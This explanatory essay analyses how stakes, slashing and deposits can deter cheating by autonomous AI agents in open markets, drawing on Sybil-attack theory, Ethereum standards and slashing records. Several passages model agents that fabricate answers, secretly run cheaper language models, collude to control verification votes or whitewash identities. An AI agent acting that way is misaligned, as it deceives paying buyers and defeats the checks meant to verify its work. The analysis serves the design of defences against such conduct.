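# Stakes, penalties and cheap identities in open markets for autonomous agents

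## What can a cheat do when identities are cheap?

In an open market for autonomous agents, software programs sell services to people and to one another, and anyone can open an account without showing who they are. The service might be a computation, a translation or a feed of price data. The seller's program quotes a price, does the work and collects the money, often with no person watching. A conventional platform identifies its sellers through business papers and verified bank details, and it can ban them, sue them or hold back their earnings. In an open market, the only information about a seller is the account and its past activity.

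Many open markets therefore ask each account for a *stake*, which is money locked up as security and returned if the account behaves. *Slashing* means destroying or confiscating part or all of a stake after a proven fault. Staking is most familiar from blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly with no central owner. On many blockchains, participants called *validators* post stakes and vote on what goes into the ledger. A validator commits *equivocation* if it signs two commitments when it can keep only one, such as two conflicting votes or two sales of the same item. It commits an *inactivity fault* if it fails to do promised work or to respond in time. A participant who asks for the stake back usually has to wait through an *unbonding period*, during which the stake can still be slashed.

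These penalties fall on accounts, so how well they deter cheating depends on who is behind an account and how easily that person can get another.

### Keys and their owners

An *identity* is an account or cryptographic key under which a participant acts in the market. A *principal* is the person or organisation that controls one or more identities. The market deals with identities, but their gains and losses go to the principal.

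A program creates an identity by generating a pair of long numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key stays secret and produces signatures, which anyone with the public key can check. A valid signature on an offer shows that whoever made the offer controls the private key, but not who that is. Nobody can tell from the public keys alone whether two identities were created on the same laptop.

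An identity is *cheap* when it costs far less to create than one act of cheating earns. Cheap identities make two kinds of abuse practical. In a *Sybil attack*, one principal gains an advantage by posing as several independent participants. In *whitewashing*, a principal abandons an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one.

### Douceur's argument

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a short Microsoft Research paper about peer-to-peer networks, is the standard account of why a market cannot simply count its participants. Douceur noted that most earlier work on electronic identity had tried to make identities persistent and hard to forge. A hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a public key already does both. Hardly anyone had asked how to tell that two identities belong to different parties.

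The networks he had in mind used redundancy for protection, giving the same file or computation to several machines so that one bad machine could do little harm. This works only if the machines have different owners. A buyer in an agent market who sends one job to three sellers and takes the majority answer makes the same assumption.

Douceur's model makes assumptions that favor the defenders. Every message arrives within a bounded time, and nobody can flood the network or break the cryptography. A participant can learn about a stranger from a trusted agency, from its own test, or from other participants. Without the agency, it has only the last two sources.

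A test that can tell two parties from one must involve a task that two can do and one cannot, so it has to use up two parties' worth of some resource. Douceur considered communication, storage and computation. For computation, the tester picks a random number y and asks for x and z such that the hash of x, y and z strung together ends in n zeros. Solving the puzzle takes work proportional to 2ⁿ⁻¹, while checking the solution takes one step. Any such test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass it ρ times. For example, someone with 500 times the computing power of the slowest honest machine can get 500 identities.

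Even that limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. An attacker who faces the tests one after another can solve a puzzle, then use the same machine to solve the next one under a new name, and repeat this indefinitely. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking to see pieces of the stored data. But they fill most of the disk for as long as they last, leaving little space for its normal use.

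Relying on other participants to vouch for newcomers is worse. Suppose a newcomer gets in once q accepted identities vouch for it. An attacker who already has q accepted identities can vouch for as many new ones as it likes. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even an attacker with the weakest machine in the network can present a new identity to each group of q participants and get that group to vouch for it. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 10, the attacker gets 100 identities.

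Douceur concluded that a system without a central authority can ensure that identities are distinct only if everyone has nearly equal resources, all identities are tested at the same time, and each identity is vouched for by more participants than there are cheats. He thought none of this was realistic at large scale. A small network of similar machines might meet these conditions, so the result applies to open systems like those discussed here, not to all systems. It also shows only what an attacker can do, not whether the attack would be profitable.

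Some systems that appear to have no authority in fact depend on one. Douceur's example was a storage network that identified machines partly by internet address, and so depended on the organizations that assign addresses. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later classified 90 papers that mention the attack and found that about half either recommended certification or offered no solution. Schemes to certify that a distinct human is behind each account are part of the same certification tradition.

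Douceur's list of resources does not include money, but his reasoning also applies to it. A market that requires a deposit from every account is running a resource test. A principal with fifty times the minimum deposit can hold fifty accounts. As with storage, the same coin cannot back two accounts at once, and the market can check at any time that the coin is still there. Once the market returns the deposit, however, the principal can use it to open another account. A deposit therefore limits how many identities a sum of money can support at one time, but it does not show how many principals there are, so a penalty has to work without that information.

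### What software agents change

Douceur opened his paper by quoting Judith Donath, who wrote that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create." Time and energy limited human fraudsters, because somebody had to write each false persona's messages and keep its story consistent.

Software agents remove much of the labour of running many identities. An owner can copy an agent, start the copies on rented machines and have another program open the accounts and coordinate them. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) argues that this makes the old problem of cheap pseudonyms more important in agent markets. An owner can also discard an agent after misconduct and suffer little personally. Computing power still costs money, but this gives the market limited protection because a copy that makes up its answers needs almost none of the computing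 power that honest work requires.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that went viral at the end of January 2026, publicly claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found a misconfigured database that let anyone read and change the platform's data. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents for each. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, because the site did not limit the rate of registration. Fortune (2026) quoted Gal Nagli of Wiz, who wrote that the platform also could not tell an AI agent from a human with a script.

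Moltbook shows how far the number of agents can exceed the number of owners when registration is free. The ratio is an average, though, and a few owners with enormous fleets could account for most of the agents. The 17,000 are owner accounts, which may not be 17,000 different people. Moltbook also wasn't a market with stakes, so it offers no evidence about penalties.

### Registries, escrow and payments for agents

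Developers have begun to build the parts of an open agent market on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs and records payments. Two proposed standards for these programs, known as ERCs (Ethereum Requests for Comment), cover identity and trust (ERC-8004) and jobs (ERC-8183). A separate protocol, x402, handles payment over the web.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, August 2025), which is still a draft standard, proposes three public registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The number is a transferable token, so a new owner can take over an agent's identity along with its record. The Reputation Registry collects feedback from clients. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by parties who re-run the job with their own money at stake.

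Ethereum's *ERC-8004* lets anyone register without a deposit. A later edition of the text acknowledges that Sybil attacks remain possible and can inflate the reputation of fake agents. It leaves slashing to whichever validation service a developer chooses.

The registries for identity and reputation went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May. They found that the Validation Registry, the part of the design that allows for stakes, was not in use on any of the three chains. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created 48.3% of all agents, and the largest created 182. The top 1% of wallets there owned 58.5% of the agents.

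Some of the concentration in those figures comes from platforms that register agents on behalf of customers, rather than from Sybils. One account that Xiong and colleagues associate with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. Many other registrations are incomplete. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid description file and a declared service.

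Unlinked identities are also a problem for honest owners. The developer of *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* runs one agent on three chains. The agent has three identity numbers and three separate reputations, and nothing on the chains proves that they belong together.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026), also a draft proposal, covers the job itself. It describes a contract with three roles. A client puts the fee into escrow, meaning that the contract holds it until the job ends. A provider submits the work. An evaluator, whom the client names at the start, accepts or rejects it. Acceptance releases the fee to the provider, while rejection or a missed deadline returns it to the client. There is no appeal. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can decide as it pleases, and they suggest reputation or staking as protection for valuable jobs. The basic contract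 locks up only the client's money, so a provider who cheats has no stake to lose.

x402 takes its name from a little-used web status code, 402, "Payment Required". In the second version of the x402 specification, a program requests a resource and the server replies with a price. The program repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation attached, and the server checks it and settles the payment on a blockchain, often through an intermediary called a facilitator. The payer appears as a wallet address. InfoQ (2026) reported over 100 million payment flows by January 2026. The protocol began at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that a new x402 Foundation with 40 members had taken charge of it. It has competition: Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) described it as one of at least two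 standards vying for machine-to-machine payments.

### One job, and four ways to abuse it

Suppose a buyer pays 100 for a computation. An honest agent spends 80 to do it and earns a profit of 20. A dishonest agent invents an answer at no cost and earns the full 100, which is 80 more than the honest agent. Suppose also that checks detect half of all fabrications.

If the buyer pays before seeing the answer, as in the basic x402 exchange, the cheat already has the money when the answer is checked, so detection alone changes nothing. Escrow helps somewhat. If the evaluator rejects every fabrication that the checks detect, the cheat collects 100 half the time and averages 50 a job, which is still 30 more than honesty earns. Cheating becomes a losing trade only if the cheat loses something beyond the fee, and a stake is the obvious candidate. An identity counts as cheap in this market if it costs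 well under 80 to create.

A principal who wants to keep the gain and avoid the penalty has four moves.

*Duplicating* means running several identities that appear to be independent. If the buyer sends the job to two sellers and compares their answers, a principal who owns both can return the same invented answer twice. The answers match, so the buyer detects nothing wrong and no stake is at risk. Buyers can duplicate too. Under ERC-8183, a client could name an evaluator that it secretly controls, receive good work, have the evaluator reject it and take the fee back.

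A principal *divides a stake* by spreading the same total money and the same total cheating over more accounts. For example, one account with 1,000 at stake becomes ten accounts with 100 each. A penalty is *identity-invariant* if dividing the stake does not change the total penalty. A rule that forgives each account's first offence is not identity-invariant, because ten accounts can have ten offences forgiven instead of one.

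A cheat can *leave early*, taking back its stake before the buyer discovers the fraud. If the market returns stakes after one week and the buyer needs two weeks to discover that an answer was invented, there is no stake left to slash.

*Returning under a new name* is called whitewashing. It needs only one identity at a time, so a limit on how many accounts a principal can hold at once does not prevent it. The new key may cost next to nothing, but Gatta and colleagues point out that the principal also loses the business the old name attracted and has to win customers again from a worse position. An agent with few regular customers has little business to lose. It can invent an answer, withdraw its stake before anyone checks, and use the same money as the stake for its next account.

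## How large must a stake be?

A stake deters cheating if the cheat's expected loss is at least as large as its gain. Let g be the extra profit from cheating on a job instead of doing it honestly, p the probability that the market detects and proves the fault, f the fraction of the stake that it then slashes, and S the stake. If the stake is still locked when the proof arrives, the cheat can expect to lose p × f × S. Cheating does not pay as long as

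p × f × S ≥ g, or equivalently S ≥ g ÷ (p × f).

In the example of the computation that sells for 100, g is 80 and p is one half. If the market slashes the whole stake, the stake must be at least 80 ÷ 0.5 = 160. A cheat with 160 at stake collects 100 every time and loses 160 half the time, so it averages 20 a job, the same as an honest agent.

Shang, Yu and Chen point out in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) that services selling answers from large language models often rely on this test without stating it. A provider can cheat by running a cheaper model than the customer paid for, and the service re-runs a random sample of queries to catch this.

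### From fines to stakes

The reasoning comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted 1974) assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. The stake needed to deter cheating likewise depends on what an agent could earn honestly. An agent that could not do the computation honestly gives up nothing by cheating, so it gains the full 100, and only a stake of 200 would keep it out.

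In Becker's theory, an offender who is indifferent to risk cares only about the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment. A one-in-twenty chance of a 2,000 fine deters such a person as much as a certain fine of 100. Offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the probability than to the size of the punishment, and Becker took American data on major felonies as a sign that most offenders enjoyed risk.

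Becker also noticed that policing uses up resources, while a fine only moves money from one person to another. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. This advice does not apply to stakes, because every honest seller has to post a stake in advance, whereas a court collects fines only from the people it convicts. If checks detected only 1% of fabrications, each seller would have to lock up 8,000 to do a job that pays 100.

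A stake is also the most that an anonymous cheat can lose. Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they cannot pay what a court orders them to pay. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that this weakens deterrence, because someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. In Shavell's model, people who are liable for every accident they cause take no care if they own very little, and take more care as they own more. In an open market, the stake takes the place of those assets, because even if the principal is rich, nobody knows whom to sue. A fine of 1,000 on an account with a stake of 160 therefore deters no more than a fine of 160.

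### Escrow and mistaken penalties

A stake of 160 is needed if a cheat who is caught keeps the payment. If the fee is held in escrow, cheating earns only 30 more per job than honest work, so slashing has to take away only 30 on average. With a detection rate of one half, a stake of 60 is enough. A caught cheat still loses 160 in total, because it forfeits the fee of 100 as well as the stake.

*ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026) derives similar conditions for a protocol that slashes companies for contradictory supply-chain records. The stake must exceed g ÷ p if liars keep their gains, and g × (1 − p) ÷ p if detection reverses them. With the numbers above, the thresholds are 160 and 80. The escrow figure is 80 instead of 60 because Cochinescu lets a detected liar keep what an honest party would have earned, whereas a seller whose answer is rejected gets nothing. Cochinescu recommends planning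 for the larger stake, since a counterfeit part may already be installed and paid for when the fraud is proved.

Checks can also flag honest work. In *BE-CTDE* (2026), learning agents forfeit their stakes when an anomaly detector flags them, so the condition for deterrence depends on how often the detector flags honest agents as well as dishonest ones. Suppose buyers pay in advance and the checks flag 10% of honest answers and half of fabricated ones. Cheating then raises the risk of losing the stake by 40 percentage points, so the stake must be 80 ÷ 0.4 = 200. But an honest seller with 200 at stake loses an average of 20 a job to mistaken slashing, its entire profit. Unless buyers pay more, a stake large enough to deter cheating also leaves honest sellers with no reason to take part.

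### Many jobs on one stake

A stake of 160 is enough for one job at a time. If it backs ten jobs that buyers have paid for in advance, a seller who invents all ten answers gains 800 and can lose at most 160, so they come out 640 ahead even if they are certain to be caught.

The stake therefore has to grow with the total that the seller could gain by cheating on all its open jobs. Ten jobs require a stake of 1,600, whether one account posts the whole sum or ten accounts post 160 each. If the market sets a minimum deposit per account, it also has to stop each account from taking on more open jobs than its stake covers.

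A market could require a smaller stake if it slashed the whole stake after one proven fault. If the ten checks are independent, at least one will detect a fabrication 99.9% of the time, and a stake of about 801 is enough. If a single blind spot hides all ten fabrications, however, the probability of detection falls back to one half and the required stake rises to 1,600. The saving also depends on the seller doing all ten jobs under one account, which a principal can avoid by opening ten accounts.

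Cochinescu sets each participant's stake at a multiple of the largest single transaction it can report, adjusted for the participant's history. If a participant has many large transactions open at once, their combined value could exceed its stake.

*Restaking* services such as EigenLayer let people use money they have staked on Ethereum as security for other services as well. The stake may be large enough for each service alone but smaller than the total someone could gain by cheating all of them.

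Over a series of jobs, penalties can shrink a stake until it no longer deters cheating. Suppose the market slashes half of the remaining stake for each detected fault. The inequality then requires a stake of 320, so that a detected cheat loses 160. After one detection, 160 remains, and a second would cost the agent 80. The expected loss from another fabrication is then only 40, but the gain is still 80.

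Shang and colleagues show that repeated dealings can weaken deterrence under partial slashing, because the penalty shrinks after each detection while the gain stays the same. Cochinescu, by contrast, writes that repeated dealings only strengthen it. If δ is the probability that a provider stays in the market for another day, the required stake rises by a factor of 1 + δpf ÷ (1 − δ). With 1% of queries audited (p = 0.01), one fifth of the stake slashed (f = 0.2) and a δ of 0.95, the increase is only 3.8%. However, Shang and colleagues estimate that 0.5% to 1.5% of providers leave each day, which implies a δ closer to 0.99 and an increase of about 20%.

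Three designs for checking language-model answers, EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn AVS, all passed the one-job test. Yet under the model, a provider that always cheated would have earned between 1.5% and 8% more than an honest one. These figures are calculated, not based on observed cheating. The market could remove the advantage by slashing the whole stake at the first fault, or by making the provider restore its stake before taking another job.

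### AgentCity's calibration

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) calculate the stake required in a proposed economy where AI agents with different owners bid for tasks. For valuable tasks, three agents do the same work and the system accepts an output if two agree. Ruan and Zhang assume that an honest agent notices a subtle manipulation half the time and that each agent has a 12% chance of being willing to collude.

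If none of the three colludes, at least one notices the manipulation with probability 0.875. With one colluder the probability is 0.75, and with two it is zero, because the colluders control the vote. Ruan and Zhang weight these figures by how likely each case is (0.681 × 0.875 + 0.279 × 0.75) and get an effective detection probability of 0.805. AgentCity slashes 33% of the stake, so the stake must be 1 ÷ (0.805 × 0.33), or about 3.8, times the gain from cheating. An agent therefore has to post $376,259 to protect a mission from which a cheat could take $100,000.

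The multiple falls to 3.35 if honest agents notice 67% of manipulations and rises to 4.81 if they notice only 33%. It is this high mostly because the system slashes only part of the stake. If the system slashed the whole stake, the multiple would be about 1.24.

The range of 3.35 to 4.81 reflects changes in only one assumption, and none of the inputs comes from observed behaviour. Three agents that run on the same language model may all miss the same fault. Ruan and Zhang calculate that the required stake is $631,145, or 6.3 times the gain, if the agents' judgements are perfectly correlated. They also count a manipulation as detected when a single honest agent notices it, although one objector would lose a two-to-one vote. If it takes two agents to reject an output, the effective detection rate drops to about 0.41 and the required stake rises to about 7.4 times the gain.

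Ruan and Zhang recommend tripling the stake to allow for errors in their estimates. That would cover either of these problems, but it means posting $1.13 million for a $100,000 mission. They also acknowledge that no stake can deter a manipulation that the checks can never detect. The stakes in their prototype deter only cheating worth less than about ten cents.

### Deposits and entry fees

AgentCity also requires a registration stake for each identity, which Ruan and Zhang suggest setting at 10% of the mission's value. For a $100,000 mission, ten identities would have to lock up $100,000 in total, which they give as the cost of a Sybil attack with ten agents.

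Registration costs an attacker less than the amount staked, because the contract returns the registration stake when an agent with no pending work deregisters, and the slashing function takes money from a separate task stake. Unless the system proves a fault and confiscates the deposit, the attacker loses only the use of the money. At an interest rate of 10% a year, which Ruan and Zhang use to estimate honest agents' costs, staking $100,000 costs about $27 a day.

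The 12% chance of collusion also depends on the registration stake. Ruan and Zhang assume that 90% of agents would be willing to collude in an open system without stakes, and that this share falls exponentially as the registration stake rises. The prototype's stake of about $2.50 lowers the share to 12%, though they concede that this amount is negligible to a determined attacker. If the same reduction required twice the deposit, effective detection would fall to 0.595 and the task stake would rise to $509,119.

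In the running example, a non-refundable entry fee of 100 would leave no profit for an agent that planned to invent one answer and disappear, even if nobody checked its work. An honest newcomer would also have to pay the fee, and would need five jobs to earn it back at a profit of 20 each. A stake of 160 would cost the same newcomer only about 0.04 a day in interest.

A seller doesn't get the fee back, though, whether or not it cheats on the next job, so the fee deters cheating only if detection forces the seller to buy a new identity. At a detection rate of one half, the fee would have to be 160 to replace the stake. Fees are better suited to making large numbers of idle identities expensive, and stakes are better suited to punishing proven faults at little cost to honest sellers.

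### Sellers with little capital

The cost to honest sellers is sometimes larger. Ruan and Zhang estimate that an agent spends between $0.10 and $1 running a language model for a task. Locking up $376,259 for one day costs about $103 at 10% interest. They warn that only operators with cheap capital could afford to take on the most valuable work, which might end up with a few well-funded incumbents. A small operator may be unable to borrow a stake that large at any interest rate.

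Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, considered the same objection to rules that require people to own a certain amount before they do something risky. Such rules can make people more careful, but they can also exclude people with few assets who ought to take part. Shavell assumed that people can influence the probability of an accident. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assumed instead that people can influence how much harm it does, and found that it can be best to ban everyone who could not pay for the harm. A seller in an agent market influences both, since it decides whether to cheat and on how many jobs, so neither result settles how high a deposit should be.

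Better checks reduce the stake for everyone. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 80% in the running example lowers the stake from 160 to 100. In AgentCity, using five agents instead of three reduces the stake for a $100,000 mission to $324,293, but the repeated work costs 1.67 times as much. The prospect of losing future business also reduces the stake a market needs, according to *AME* (2026), a framework for paying contributors to generative AI.

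Escrow lowers the required stake from 160 to 60, but this eases the burden on poor sellers only if they can pay for computing later. A seller paid in advance can use its fee of 100 to cover the computing cost of 80, while a seller under escrow has to find that money itself until it is paid. If the computing must be paid for up front, the seller has 140 tied up during the job either way: a stake of 160 plus costs of 80 minus the fee of 100 with advance payment, or a stake of 60 plus costs of 80 under escrow.

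Another answer is insurance, where an insurer covers the losses a seller causes, or posts the stake for it, in return for a premium. Poor sellers have little reason to buy this insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's earlier example, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay. Shavell therefore considered making insurance compulsory, and found that this tends to make customers more careful if insurers can observe their care, and less careful if insurers cannot. An insurer might be able to set a sensible premium if it could inspect an agent's software and re-run some of its jobs, but with only the agent's public key it would know no more than anyone else in the market.

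Sellers can also borrow their stake. Ruan and Zhang suggest pools in which many small investors share the risk of slashing, as in the Ethereum staking pools Lido and Rocket Pool. This lets a capable seller with little money take part, but it shifts most of the penalty onto the investors. If a seller puts up only a tenth of a stake of 160, a proven fabrication costs it 16. At a detection rate of one half, its expected loss is 8, against a gain of 80. The investors lose the other 144 if the fabrication is proven, so the deterrent depends on whether they can identify the seller and make it repay them.

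## How are conflicting commitments detected and punished?

In the running example, checks catch only half of all fabricated answers, so the stake has to be twice the gain. Equivocation, where an agent signs two commitments it cannot both keep, is much easier to prove. The signed commitments are the evidence, and anyone with the agent's public key can check both signatures in a fraction of a second. Nobody has to repeat the work, judge its quality or trust a witness.

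The evidence is also hard to fake, because an accuser would need the participant's private key to forge the second message. A participant that keeps its key safe and never signs conflicting messages therefore faces little risk from false reports.

This works only if a program can detect the conflict from the messages alone and someone holds both messages. A cheat who privately sends conflicting messages to two victims leaves each with half the proof. On a blockchain, validators broadcast their votes, so someone usually gets both conflicting votes quickly.

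### Double votes and surround votes

Ethereum's rules derive from a design in *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017). A blockchain sometimes splits into two branches, and a validator with nothing to lose would vote for both to be sure of backing the winner, so Casper makes voting for both an offence.

Validators in Casper vote on *checkpoints*, which are blocks at regular intervals (every hundredth block in the original design). Each vote links an earlier checkpoint, the source, to a later one on the same branch, the target. If validators with at least two thirds of the total stake vote for the same link from an already justified source, they *justify* the target. They *finalise* a justified checkpoint, which users can then treat as permanent, by voting with the same two-thirds majority for a link from it to the next checkpoint.

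A validator breaks the rules in either of two ways:

- In a *double vote*, it signs two different votes with targets at the same height, for example two different versions of checkpoint 4.
- In a *surround vote*, it signs one vote whose span encloses the span of another, for example a vote from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 6 and another from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 4.

The harm in a surround vote is less obvious. The vote from 3 to 4 helps to finalise checkpoint 3. The vote from 2 to 6 can then support a different branch that leaves out checkpoint 3.

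Buterin and Griffith dropped two further rules from an earlier version so that an offence would never depend on the state of the chain. A program can therefore prove an offence from the two votes alone. Ethereum today also punishes a validator that proposes two different blocks for the same *slot*, a twelve-second turn to add a block, as *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) describes.

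### Why a third of the stake must be at fault

Buterin and Griffith used these rules to prove a result called *accountable safety*. If validators finalise two conflicting checkpoints, then validators with at least a third of the total stake have provably broken a rule.

Two groups that each hold two thirds of the stake must share at least one third of it, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. The proof starts from this overlap. If the two conflicting checkpoints are at the same height, the validators in both groups have signed two targets at that height, which is a double vote.

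Suppose instead that one branch finalised checkpoint 3, with a link from 3 to 4, and the other branch finalised checkpoint 6. The second branch must have reached height 6 through a series of links. None of them can end at height 3 or 4, since validators holding a third of the stake would again have cast double votes. One link must therefore jump from height 2 or below to height 5 or above, enclosing the link from 3 to 4. The validators who voted for both links have cast surround votes.

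This basic proof assumes that the validators stay the same. Buterin and Griffith point out that if they change, one set of validators can finalise a checkpoint on one branch while a completely different set finalises a conflicting checkpoint on the other, without anyone signing two conflicting votes. They therefore required two thirds of both the outgoing and the incoming validators to support each link, so that the groups overlap again.

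The theorem shows that the culprits can be identified, but they may still escape the penalty. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, point out that a slashing takes effect only once validators include it in a finalised block. A coalition that controlled what went into blocks could leave out the reports against itself until it had withdrawn its stake. Chung and Liu-Zhang call this attack idealised, and it needs more than the third of voting power that suffices to break safety. Buterin and Griffith expected honest validators to respond to such censorship by moving to another branch, but argued this only informally.

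Sellers in an agent market are usually in a weaker position than these validators. If the slashing contract runs on a large blockchain, the sellers cannot control which reports go into its blocks.

### From the report to the forced exit

On Ethereum, slashing begins when someone finds two conflicting messages and a validator includes them in a block. One report can cover many validators if they all signed the same pair of votes. The rest of the process takes about 36 days.

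The network deducts an initial penalty of 1/4096 of the validator's balance under the rules in Ethereum's *Electra* specification, part of the Pectra upgrade of May 2025. A validator with the minimum of 32 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) loses about 0.0078 ETH. Before Pectra, the fraction was 1/32, and the same validator lost 1 ETH.

Pectra cut the initial penalty because of another change in the same upgrade. It raised the maximum stake for one validator from 32 to 2,048 ETH so that large operators could merge thousands of validators into fewer, bigger ones. *EIP-7251*, which proposed the higher limit, noted that the initial penalty made bigger validators riskier to run. At the old rate of 1/32 of the stake, one mistake with a full-sized validator would have cost 64 ETH at once, compared with 0.5 ETH now.

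The network also pays a reward for the report, by default to the validator that includes it in a block. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*, a guide from a company that tracks validators, explains that the reward is small to avoid encouraging spam and false reports. Since Pectra it has been 1/4096 of the offender's balance, equal to the initial penalty. If one of a principal's validators reports another, the principal therefore recovers the initial penalty but not the later losses.

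At the same time, the network starts to remove the offender from the set of active validators. The offender cannot withdraw the rest of its stake for about 36 days, during which the network treats it as absent and charges it for every missed vote. Figment's *Beyond the Basics*, a guide from a staking company, puts these charges at about 0.05 ETH.

Halfway through, after 18 days, comes the *correlation penalty*, which grows with the share of all stake slashed in the 18 days before the offence and the 18 days after it. If b is the validator's balance and x is that share, the penalty is

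b × 3x, up to a maximum of b.

If validators together holding 1% of all stake are slashed in that period, each loses 3% of its balance. At 10%, each loses 30%, and at one third, the case the accountable-safety theorem describes, each loses everything. An isolated offender loses almost nothing at this stage.

Casper, by contrast, took a validator's entire deposit for any violation. Ethereum's penalties started low and increased over time. According to Rated, the initial penalty for a 32 ETH validator rose from 0.25 ETH at launch to 0.5 and then 1 ETH. The multiplier in the correlation penalty went from 1 to 2 to 3 over the same upgrades, according to *Part 2* of the Eth2 Book, a technical handbook. Pectra reversed only the increase in the initial penalty. During the debate, *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* (mike and barnabé, 2023) also suggested a gentler correlation penalty that rises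 with the square of x, but Ethereum kept the linear one.

A lone offender with 32 ETH now loses about 0.06 ETH in total, or 0.18% of its stake. This makes sense for Ethereum, because one validator that votes twice can hardly harm the ledger and only a large group is dangerous. The same percentage would be far too lenient for a market. A seller that could gain 100 by breaking a promise would need a stake of more than 55,000 for the penalty to exceed the gain, even if the market caught it every time.

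### Deterrence or operator error?

According to Rated's *Slashings*, Ethereum had slashed 573 validators by June 2026, counting from the start of its staking system in December 2020. The slashings fell on 151 days, and the largest incident involved 77 validators. These totals are approximate, since MigaLabs found cases where public explorers (websites that display blockchain data) disagreed about who had been slashed.

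Only 414 of the roughly 1.17 million Ethereum validators that had ever made a deposit had been slashed by February 2024, according to Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking*. Consensys, which runs a staking business, said that as far as it knew, every case was an operational error.

The usual error is to run the same key on two machines. An operator sets up a backup or moves a validator to new hardware while the old copy is still running, and both copies vote. Neither copy has a record of what the other has signed, so they eventually sign different votes for the same height.

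SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) describes two slashing incidents on 10 September 2025 among validators that used its software, which divides the running of a validator among several operators. One validator was slashed shortly before noon, and a cluster of 39 followed about an hour and a half later. Ankr, the staking company that owned the cluster, confirmed that it had started a parallel copy by mistake during maintenance. SSV Network left the cause of the single case open. It had an interest in clearing its own software, but Ankr's admission supports its account of the larger incident.

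CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reported that one validator lost 0.3 ETH and that the group's losses could exceed $52,000 if the others lost as much. Both the headline and the estimate seem to overstate the losses. Thirty-nine initial penalties of 0.0078 ETH add up to 0.3 ETH, so that figure may be the loss for the whole cluster. If each of the 40 validators held 32 ETH, the full sequence of penalties would have cost the group around 2.5 ETH in total.

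Earlier incidents were similar. Everstake, another staking company, says that 75 validators run by Staked were slashed because of a bug Staked introduced while trying to make its system more efficient, and that 11 run by RockLogic were slashed because of duplicated keys. Both large professional operators and people staking on their own make these mistakes. Rated attributes 243 of the 573 slashings to operators with more than 5,000 validators and 227 to solo stakers.

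The record is good evidence that detection works. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) examined the first 248 slashings, 230 for conflicting votes and 18 for conflicting blocks, and found that the network had identified 81% of them within ten slots, or two minutes. *Don't Trust, Verify*, a case study of the explorer Beaconcha.in, found that recording errors by the explorer explained every case in which a slashable act appeared to have gone unpunished. The explorer had listed more than 75% of slashable acts that way.

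The slashing record is much weaker evidence of deterrence. An attack that someone considered and abandoned leaves no trace, so a clean record could mean that the penalty deterred attackers or that there were none. The validators known to have been slashed by accident had nothing to gain from voting twice, and a penalty cannot deter someone from a mistake they do not know they are making.

Pectra cut the cost of an isolated offence from a little over 1 ETH to about 0.06 ETH, which allows a rough test of whether lower penalties make operators careless. Rated's figures imply 92 slashings in the year to June 2026, after the cut, and 50 in the year before, nearly all of which was under the old penalty. But 50 of the 92 appear to be Ankr's, and without them the number fell slightly, to 42. This suggests that operators did not become careless after the cut, though the counts are small. They are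 also little evidence about deliberate attackers, because the penalty for a large coordinated attack did not change.

To avoid penalties, Consensys keeps a record of every recent signature and checks each new one against it before signing. Agent owners would need a similar safeguard, because a seller's program that restarts from a backup, or runs as several copies under one key, can sell the same thing twice without anyone intending fraud. The proof shows only that the key signed both sales, so the contract would slash the owner whether the double sale was accidental or deliberate.

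### One hour, sold twice

Suppose an agent owns one machine and signs a sale of an hour on it, from 14:00 to 15:00 tomorrow, for 100, then signs a second sale of the same hour to a different buyer. To make this punishable, the market needs a standard form for sales that lists the seller's key, the machine, the hour and the buyer. A contract can then apply a rule much like Casper's first: no key may sign two sales with the same machine and hour but different buyers. Whoever submits such a pair receives part of the seller's stake as a finder's fee.

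Buyers see only their own contracts, so the market also needs a public log. A sale could count as valid only once the seller has posted it there, perhaps with the buyer's name and the price hidden by a hash. Someone comparing the entries would find the conflict before the hour begins.

If detection is certain and the whole stake is slashed, the stake only has to match the extra income. That is 100 for one double sale, or 900 if the agent could sell the same hour to ten buyers before anyone compared the entries.

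If the first buyer cancels, the seller may sell the hour again, but it will then have signed two sales of the same hour. Two signed sales would no longer be enough to prove a violation, so the contract would also have to check whether the first buyer had signed a release. Buterin and Griffith avoided this problem by giving validators no way to take back a vote.

### The same hour under two names

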